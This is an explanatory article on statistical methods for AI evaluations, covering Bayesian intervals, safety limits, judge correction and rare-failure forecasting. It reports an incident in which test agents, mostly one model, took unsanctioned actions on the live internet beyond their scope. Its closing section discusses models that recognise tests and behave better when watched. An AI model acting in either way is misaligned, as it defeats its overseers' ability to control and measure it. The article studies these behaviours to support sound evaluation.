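METR's suite of 228 tasks is large for an agent evaluation. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) point out in *HiBayES* that a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so many evaluators can run only a few dozen tasks, a handful of times each. With so little data, the usual formula for a 95% interval and the bootstrap both tend to give intervals that are too narrow. The main alternative is a Bayesian model, which partly makes up for the lack of data with assumptions about which success rates are plausible.

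### How standard intervals fail

The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for every accuracy, and counted how many intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 92.5% of the intervals did, and the share was lower with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true accuracy less than 95% of the time.

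Much of the shortfall comes from tests in which the simulated model gets all or none of the questions right, because both methods then give an interval of zero width. If all accuracies are equally likely, then so are all numbers of correct answers. With ten questions, this means 2 tests out of 11 have such a result, so coverage can't exceed 82%. With 100 questions, 2 tests out of 101 do, which accounts for most of the missing 2.5 points. The formula does better for models of middling ability, with 89% coverage on ten questions when the true accuracy is 50%.

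For a single model and independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that rate. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform *prior*, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. After S successes in N attempts, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), which in effect adds one success and one failure to the observed counts. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, the usual formula gives 77% to 103%, the bootstrap 75% to 100%, and both replacements about 70% to 97%.

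The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which guarantees correct average coverage. In further simulations with different true distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual formula. The Wilson interval also performed well and needs no prior, so the advice for this simple case does not depend on the choice of prior.

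Wilson intervals don't allow for grouped results, such as several runs of one task. For these, Bowyer and colleagues use a beta-binomial model in which each group's success rate comes from

Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

where θ is the overall mean and d is larger when the groups are more alike. In their simulations, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors fell short when there were few questions. Here too, the simulated data came from the model being tested, and no prior-free method did as well.

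### What partial pooling does to 3 successes in 4 runs

HiBayES, a method and software package from the UK's AI Security Institute, extends this idea to data with many levels, such as runs within tasks within subject areas. A simple version for one agent is

successes on task j ~ Binomial(runs of task j, p_j)

log-odds of p_j = μ + σ × z_j, where z_j ~ Normal(0, 1)

Here p_j is the agent's success rate on task j, μ sets the success rate on a typical task, and σ sets how much success rates vary across tasks. The model resembles NIST's mixed model but adds priors for μ and σ.

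Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 4 runs on one task, while its mean over all tasks is 30%. An estimate of 75% would ignore the other tasks, and an estimate of 30% would assume that all tasks are equally hard. A multilevel model gives something in between, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. The arithmetic is easiest with the beta-binomial version. If θ is 0.3 and d is known, the estimate is

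(3 + 0.3d) / (4 + d)

so the other tasks count as much as d extra runs with a 30% success rate. The model infers d from the spread of results across tasks:

| Standard deviation of success rates across tasks (points) | d | Estimate for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 0.2 | 73% |
| 26 | 2 | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 38% |

If an agent's success rate on most tasks is between 10% and 50%, three successes in four runs on one task are probably luck. But if the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never, the same result is good evidence that the task is one of the easier ones.

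Partial pooling makes estimates more accurate on average, but it can understate a real exception. An evaluator checking for one dangerous capability should report the raw result of 3 out of 4 as well as the pooled estimate.

### From the posterior to a metric distribution

The posterior of a multilevel model has no simple formula, so a computer draws thousands of sets of values for μ, σ and the p_j. How often it draws a set is proportional to how well the set fits both the data and the priors. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains of draws, discard the first 2,000 in each, and keep the next 2,000 to 4,000. Computing the metric for each set gives a metric distribution, and its middle 95% is a *credible interval*. The data stay fixed and the unknown success rates vary, unlike in the bootstrap.

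The evaluator still has to choose the estimand. Averaging the drawn p_j gives the mean for the tasks in the file, while simulating new tasks from μ and σ gives the mean for similar tasks in general. Converting μ alone into a percentage gives the success rate on a typical task, which is neither of these means. If that rate is 20% and σ is 2, the mean over tasks is about 30%. Moss drew the same distinction between typical and marginal time horizons.

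### Two domains with thousands of questions

In one case study, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Using HiBayES, they estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%).

They warn that ordinary standard errors were much narrower than their intervals. But a 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The usual 95% interval for coding, 47% plus or minus 2.8 points, is practically the same as theirs.

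The methods differ on overall performance. Averaging all 8,025 answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions are about reasoning, while HiBayES gives a figure midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Luettgau and colleagues call the plain average an overestimate, but it measures performance on a random question from the file, whereas the HiBayES figure gives the two domains equal weight. An evaluator could also get an equally weighted figure by averaging the two domain scores.

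Priors can matter enormously when a test has few questions, though they hardly matter with thousands, and this case study's priors would be a poor choice for a small test. Under these priors, domains differ very little, with a standard deviation that is probably below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, whereas the observed gap between coding and reasoning is about 1.8. If each domain had only 20 questions and the model got 9 and 17 of them right, the same priors would pull the estimates from 45% and 85% to about 63% and 65%. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting the model, which should reveal this problem.

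They also treat two AI models as equivalent if one credible interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky for small tests. A model tested on three tasks has such a wide interval that it would count as equivalent to most others. Bowyer and colleagues instead use the posterior draws to calculate the probability that one model is better than the other. An evaluator can calculate the probability that the gap is below a chosen margin in the same way.

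### An agent benchmark and a comparison of four methods

HiBayES's agent case study uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants at three levels of difficulty. Luettgau and colleagues ran four AI models from late 2024 and early 2025 about ten times per task, some at several levels of reasoning effort, and collected 11,650 results. Most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 100%. A binomial model without separate rates for tasks can't represent this pattern, so they also fitted a beta-binomial model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page, the beta-binomial model had better estimated accuracy on new data, and more reasoning effort improved the results of some AI models.

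*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares four methods on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark:

| Method | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| Naive intervals | Biased estimates, and a risk of false differences between models |
| Bootstrap over single items | The same |
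| Cluster bootstrap | Allows for grouping, but estimates shift a lot with the amount of data |
| Multilevel Bayesian model | Less bias on question answering, and the most stable estimates on the agent benchmark |

When the amount of agent data changed, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning effort moved a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's.

Stability is useful, but a strong prior makes an estimate stable even when it is wrong, as in the example with 20 questions per domain. The bootstrap doesn't change the estimate it is applied to, so the instability comes from taking plain averages of small samples. The comparison supports partial pooling for estimating effects from sparse data. Testing whether the Bayesian intervals also have better coverage requires simulations with known true values.

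### Where the two intervals agree and where they part

On most GAIA tasks, an agent either solves the task in all four runs or fails all four. If every task were like this, repeated runs would add no information, and the evaluator would be estimating the share of tasks that the agent can solve. A Bayesian model that allows for all-or-nothing tasks would then reduce to the beta posterior used by Bowyer and colleagues. The last column replaces the uniform prior with one that expects a success rate of about 10% and has the weight of ten imaginary tasks, one solved and nine failed.

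| Tasks | Solved | Cluster bootstrap | Bayesian, uniform prior | Bayesian, sceptical prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 50 | 40–60% | 40–60% | 37–56% |
| 20 | 10 | 30–70% | 30–70% | 21–54% |
| 12 | 1 | 0–25% | 2–36% | 1–24% |

When the agent solves half the tasks, the intervals from the bootstrap and the uniform prior agree even for 20 tasks, but they differ when it solves 1 task out of 12. About 35% of the resamples leave out the solved task and give a score of zero, so the bootstrap interval starts at zero even though the agent has solved a task. The interval also ends at 25%, which excludes a success rate of 30%, although an agent with that rate would solve at most one of the 12 tasks about 8% of the time.

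The sceptical prior makes little difference with 100 tasks but matters much more with 20 or 12. When an agent solves 10 of 20 tasks, the prior lowers the top of the interval from 70% to 54%. That may be reasonable if earlier versions of the agent solved about 10% of the tasks. But a newer version might be much better, and a safety evaluator would not want the prior to hide the improvement.

### Uniform priors and similar tasks

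Even a uniform prior can be a strong assumption if the evaluator applies it to each task separately. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) does this instead of pooling the tasks, which gives a simple formula that needs no simulation. The prior adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each task. With 30 tasks, four runs of each and 6 successes overall, the raw score is 5%, but the posterior mean is (6 + 30) / (120 + 60), or 20%, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 25%. A multilevel model avoids this overestimate because it uses the data from all the tasks to estimate how rare success is.

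Hariri and colleagues mainly want to rank models, and the imaginary results don't affect the ranking, which always matches the one from plain averages. On two maths contests, their method needed about 44 and 27 runs on average to settle on the final ranking of 11 models. Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, needed about 70 and 49. A plain average would have done equally well, so the improvement comes from not using pass@k.

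Partial pooling also assumes that the tasks are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the results, the evaluator has no reason to expect more success on one task than on another. GAIA's easy and hard tasks are not exchangeable, so Luettgau and colleagues include difficulty in the model. The tasks then only have to be exchangeable within each difficulty level.

Near-duplicate tasks are harder to deal with. Llewellyn and colleagues group prompts by meaning, assume one success rate per group, and give every group equal weight. For one small language model and one set of attack prompts, this changed the estimated success rate from 31% (interval 22% to 40%) to 26% (interval 24% to 28%). The narrower interval is odd, since grouping similar prompts leaves fewer independent observations. It probably narrowed because it describes the average over the groups in this test and leaves out the variation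 that other groups would add. A Bayesian interval can therefore be too narrow for new tasks, just like an interval from a bootstrap that resamples only the runs.

The bootstrap assumes less about the shape of the data than a multilevel model does, but it can only resample tasks that are in the sample. A multilevel model can allow for tasks that the agent solves half the time even if the sample contains none, although their estimated share depends on the assumed distribution. Neither method can measure how well an agent browses the web if no task involves browsing.

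For a hundred or more tasks with a good mix of successes and failures, the cluster bootstrap is simpler and needs no prior. For a few dozen tasks, a multilevel model is usually better, provided the evaluator reports results under at least two defensible priors. If the conclusion changes with the prior, the evaluation needs more tasks. Some Bayesian methods suit only small samples. Arawjo found that one for paired yes-or-no results deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

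### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually run every task the same number of times, even when the answer is clear after a few runs. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a program that uses the posterior to end testing early:

1. Run the tasks in random order, and update the posterior for each task and for the overall mean as results come in.
2. Stop repeating a task when its 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points.
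3. Stop the whole evaluation when the interval for the mean is narrow enough.
4. As a fallback, stop when more data has almost ceased to narrow the interval.

The program doesn't put a price on each run. The evaluator decides how much precision is worth paying for by choosing the width.

Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, which combined three types of score (yes-or-no, ratings from 0 to 10, and continuous) with low, middle and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items with ten runs of each. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores would have differed from those of the full evaluation by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most.

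Those savings may not carry over to small agent evaluations, since all nine settings used question-answering or writing benchmarks. Some scores may also not have been known to within the chosen width. On one benchmark, the model got about half of 198 questions right. Even 1,980 fully independent results would give a 97% interval 4.9 points wide, so the fallback rule probably ended that test early. The shortened and full evaluations used the same items, so their agreement shows that the extra runs added little, but not how much the score would change with other items.

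Stopping early is most dangerous when the event of interest is rare. A string of early failures makes the interval narrow, so the program might stop just before the first success. To prevent this, the program multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. If every run has failed so far, the width is roughly inversely proportional to the number of runs, so reaching the threshold takes about five times as much data. The program makes no such adjustment near 100%, so an evaluator who scores safe answers as 1 and unsafe answers as 0 gets no extra protection against missing a rare unsafe answer. Reversing the scoring before using the program provides that protection.

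## Showing that a failure rate is below a safety limit

For a safety decision, a developer may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. A complete claim for the refusal test could be: "With 95% confidence, the share of unsafe answers is below 8% for requests drawn at random from this collection, in wordings like this writer's, sent to this version of the chatbot with these settings and graded by this judge." If the collection, the settings or the judge changes, the evidence may no longer support the claim.

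With 95% confidence, the procedure would approve the chatbot at most 5% of the time if its true failure rate were 8% or more. Only the upper end of the interval matters here, so the evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate instead of 1.96. In the refusal test, that gives 6% + 1.645 × 0.92% = 7.5%. The test supports a limit of 8% but not a limit of 7%, although the estimate is below both.

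### No failures in 300 trials

This method does not work when a test has no failures, because the interval then has zero width, whether it is calculated from the standard error or with a bootstrap. After 300 trials without a failure, either interval would wrongly exclude even a failure rate of one in 1,000.

A valid limit comes from asking which failure rates could plausibly produce a clean test. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

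(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

With N = 300, p is 0.99%. A chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass all 300 trials less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the limit is roughly 3/N, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million.

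Requiring a perfect record also rejects many systems that are well below the limit. An evaluator who can afford more trials can allow a few failures. For a limit of 1%:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 3 | 773 | 99% | 46% |

The evaluator has to choose a row before the test. Suppose they plan 299 trials, see one failure, and then run another 174 to try to meet the second row's standard. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

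### Many answers to a few requests

N in the formula is the number of independent trials. Suppose the 300 clean answers consist of 20 answers to each of 15 requests. If the chatbot either always fails or never fails on a given request, 20 answers to it give no more information than one. N is then 15, and the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/15), or 18%. No other pattern of failures across requests gives a higher limit, so the 18% limit holds for any pattern, provided the 15 requests are a random sample.

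The real limit is probably lower. In the refusal test, differences between requests made up about a quarter of the variance of a single score. If the same were true here, a beta-binomial model would give a limit of 3.0%. If instead most requests never fail and the rest all fail at the same rate, the limit would be 5.2%. The test can't show which figure is right, because data without failures contain no evidence about how failures cluster. The evaluator needs either failure data from an earlier version or a similar system, or more requests.

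*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as advisers to a renter who is talking to a possible scammer. Each model saw 240 scam conversations, and none explicitly endorsed an unsafe step, such as sending the scammer a deposit. If the conversations were independent, the upper limit on each model's failure rate would be 1.2%. But they consist of 12 scam versions of each of only 20 scenarios. If a model would fail either all versions of a scenario or none, the limit is 14%. Pooling the five models gives 1,200 conversations without a failure, but it adds no scenarios, and the pooled rate wouldn't describe any one model.

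The definition of failure matters as much as the count. The share of scams in which a model took any protective step, such as warning the renter, ranged from 0% to 96.3%, yet a model at each end of that range made no unsafe endorsements.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge in simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the Wilson interval would be 4.5% to 14.4%.

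The runs covered seven models and two simulated networks, one established and one new. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
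| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

The overall 8.2% averages over models that behaved very differently, so it depends on how often AISI ran each one. Weighting all seven models equally would lower it to 3.4%. The other five models had about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

The runs were not independent either. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mostly from one sustained line of activity, and reports that some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. In several runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. The ten runs may therefore represent only a few independent events, and all the intervals above are probably too narrow.

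The population is just as unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not specifically told the agents to avoid such actions. It stresses that the public cannot use the models in this configuration and that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, so the 8.2% is not an estimate for ordinary use. A single serious run was enough for AISI to decide that it should tighten internet access and monitor evaluations as they run, so it did not need such an estimate.

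Error bars are less misleading than a point estimate alone, as long as the evaluator publishes the test conditions with them. Critics object that error bars lend false precision, and the interval for this count, 4.5% to 14.4%, does look like a careful measurement even though it assumes an independence that is inconsistent with AISI's own account. But the point estimate of 8.2% has the same problems with grouping and population, and it also leaves out sampling error. For the five other models, reporting only "0%" would be more misleading than any interval. For AISI's test, the counts for each model and a description of the set-up are more informative than either summary, and the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty.

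### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these limits are calculated as if the verdicts were correct. Suppose the safety limit is 10%, a chatbot's true failure rate is 12%, and the judge flags 60% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones. The judge will flag about 8.1% of all answers, so the chatbot will appear to be below the safety limit however many answers the evaluator collects.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a small set of answers that people have labelled:

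1. Have people label a random sample of answers as safe or unsafe, and have the judge grade the same answers. This gives estimates of T, the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, and F, the share of safe answers that it flags.
2. Have the judge alone grade a much larger sample.
3. Convert the limit α on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of flagged answers, α' = F + (T − F) × α.
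4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and approve the chatbot only if the judge flags a smaller share than the result.

For 95% confidence, the margin is

1.645 × √(α'(1 − α')/n + α² × T(1 − T)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F)/n₀)

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe answers that people labelled. The last two terms cover the uncertainty in T and F, and a larger n does not reduce them.

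Suppose that people label 200 answers, 12 of them unsafe, and that the judge grades another 10,000. With a limit of 10%, T = 90% and F = 2%, α' is 10.8% and the margin is 2.1 points, so the evaluator approves the chatbot if the judge flags less than 8.7%. For a chatbot with a true failure rate of 6%, the normal approximation gives these chances of approval:

| Evidence | Chance of approval |
| --- | --- |
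| 200 human labels alone | 62% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of unsafe and 5% of safe answers | 64% |
| With a judge that flags 90% of unsafe and 2% of safe answers | 86% |

A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 20 is almost useless here, even with 10,000 verdicts. Feng and colleagues derive a general condition that a judge must meet to improve on the human labels alone.

In simulations and on datasets of toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the method kept wrongful approvals to about 5%. With a good judge, it also approved more of the systems whose failure rate was truly below the limit than a test using human labels alone. *Prediction-powered inference*, which adjusts the judge's average by its measured error on the human-labelled answers, usually did better still. But all the practical methods fell well short of a test given the exact values of T and F, so the main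 limitation is having few human labels.

The method assumes that both samples are independent draws from the same population and that the human labels are correct. If people labelled ordinary conversations and the judge then graded attacks, T and F might no longer apply. The guarantee is also less exact than the abstract's claim of finite-sample control over wrongful approvals, because the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of unsafe answers that people labelled. With 12 such answers, the error term may not be small.

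Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare, but the judge's false alarms are a bigger obstacle. With a limit of 0.1% and the better judge above, α' is 2.088%, while a chatbot that never fails would still have 2% of its answers flagged. Measuring F precisely enough to distinguish these two rates would take about 68,000 human-labelled safe answers. If people graded independent answers themselves, 3,000 answers without a failure would support the same limit.

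### Weighting the test by expected use

A failure rate also depends on how often each kind of request occurs. Software engineers describe these frequencies with an *operational profile*, a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will receive in use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational profiles to language models in a method called HIP-LLM.

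Suppose a chatbot fails on 0.1% of coding tasks and 2% of medical ones. The same measurements then give different results for different users:

| Operational profile | Failure rate | Chance of 100 tasks without a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% coding, 5% medical | 0.2% | 82% |
| 50% coding, 50% medical | 1.05% | 35% |

The last column shows what HIP-LLM calls reliability, the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. Reliability can be much less reassuring than a failure rate. After 300 clean independent trials, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 0.99% on the failure rate, the same as the formula for a clean test gives. But the probability that the next 300 trials will also be clean is 301/601, or about 50%.

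HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. Results in one subdomain inform the estimates for others in the same domain, as with partial pooling in HiBayES, but it treats the domains as independent. It combines the estimates using weights from the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cite OpenAI's data on how people use ChatGPT as evidence consistent with this idea.

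Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also avoid committing to a single prior. The user supplies a range of plausible priors, and the method gives an envelope containing all the resulting posteriors, much like Ferson's probability boxes. After 300 trials without a failure, a prior worth 100 imaginary trials gives an upper limit of 0.75% if it includes one failure and 2.3% if it includes five. If experts disagree about which prior is right, the evidence supports a limit of 2.5% but not 1%. They applied the method to several benchmark datasets and obtained envelopes for subdomains, domains and whole models.

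HIP-LLM's main assumption is that tasks are independent draws from the operational profile, each in a session with no memory of earlier ones. The paper states that this excludes long conversations and agents whose later steps depend on earlier ones. HIP-LLM would therefore not have suited AISI's runs, in which agents worked through many steps and sometimes used what other agents had left behind.

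### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A system that answers a billion requests can fail often even if its failure rate is far below anything that 3,000 clean trials could establish. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test request by measuring the probability that it produces a harmful answer, even when the answers collected so far are all safe. They then extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the test to the riskier ones likely to appear in a larger deployment:

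1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test request.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to rarer requests and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Under fairly general conditions they follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one known as the Gumbel distribution. Suppose that the riskiest 1% of test requests have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The line then gives:

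| Riskiest requests | Minimum chance of a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

One answer to each of 1,000 such requests would almost certainly have shown no failures.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's word probabilities, a method that can measure probabilities far too small to find by sampling. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, however, their forecasts were off by an average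 factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Forecasts that were too low, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of theirs and 72% of the simpler method's.

A specific answer is only a proxy for the danger, because a model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled answers repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 requests, and checked each answer for a word that would indicate harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would produce answers containing that word more than half the time.

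The forecasts depend on test and deployment requests coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and the largest deployments in their study were only about 1,000 times the size of the test. Each line is fitted to ten points, so another sample of requests could give a noticeably different forecast. The method does not yet include an interval for that error, although Jones and colleagues suggest adding one.

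### Regressions between versions

A developer who updates a model needs to know whether it has become less safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after further training. With 1,000 independent answers from each version, that would be four failures before the training and nine after. If the two versions were equally safe, 13 failures would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. Reliably detecting a change of this size would take about 4,000 answers from each version.

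Kaplan compares model versions on the same questions and calibrates the measurement. A *null test* compares two samples from the same version, which should differ only by chance. Kaplan then retrains the model on known amounts of harmful advice to see how small a change the test can detect. When the test finds no difference between versions, the result includes a bound on how large a difference it could have missed. The bootstrap resamples whole questions, each with its six paraphrases.

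On two small open models, this method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' answers, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would have. In the AILuminate experiment, the judges mattered most, but a judge's constant leniency cancels out when the same judge grades both versions.

A safety claim can depend heavily on one setting, such as whether a model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained copies of a reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With reasoning on, copies trained on up to 75% harmful advice behaved like the copy trained only on correct advice, and behavior clearly changed only at 90%. With reasoning off, the copies' behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on could correctly report no detectable regression, yet a customer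 who switched reasoning off to save money would get a less safe model.

### Worst cases, attackers and recognised tests

A metric distribution can support claims about average failure rates, and about differences between systems or versions, for the population the evaluator sampled. With more assumptions, it can also describe how failure rates vary across that population. Other safety claims need a different kind of evidence.

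As with prompt wordings, a low average failure rate gives almost no protection against attackers who search for the worst case and adapt when an attempt fails. The scammers in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues could not adapt because their messages were fixed in advance, so even a large and varied set of such conversations would be weak evidence about a scammer who does.

Developers can search for the worst case directly, for example by having a program optimise prompts until one works. A success proves that the weakness exists, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a failure rate, because its attempts are not random draws from any population of interest. Jones and colleagues point out that these searches can also find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by testing the wrong inputs.

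If the evaluator knows that no kind of request is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, they can conclude that the failure rate is at most five times as high, so an upper limit of 1% from the test becomes 5% in deployment. The 5% limit doesn't cover requests that the test left out, or a system with new tools or different filters.

The hardest problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time in real use, but recognises 90% of test inputs as tests and never fails on those. Its measured failure rate will be 1%, and more inputs of the same kind will only narrow the interval around that figure. Kaplan cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

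The evidence on how often this distorts results is mixed. Kaplan reports that researchers have trained a model to behave differently in tests, but also that reasoning models seem to behave much the same when they say they are being tested. In Kaplan's own experiment, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, though Kaplan does not rule out an effect. Readings of the models' internal activations, a partly independent check, changed steadily with the share of harmful advice even while the reasoning model's answers stayed the same. Outside evaluators of commercial models usually lack the access needed for such readings.
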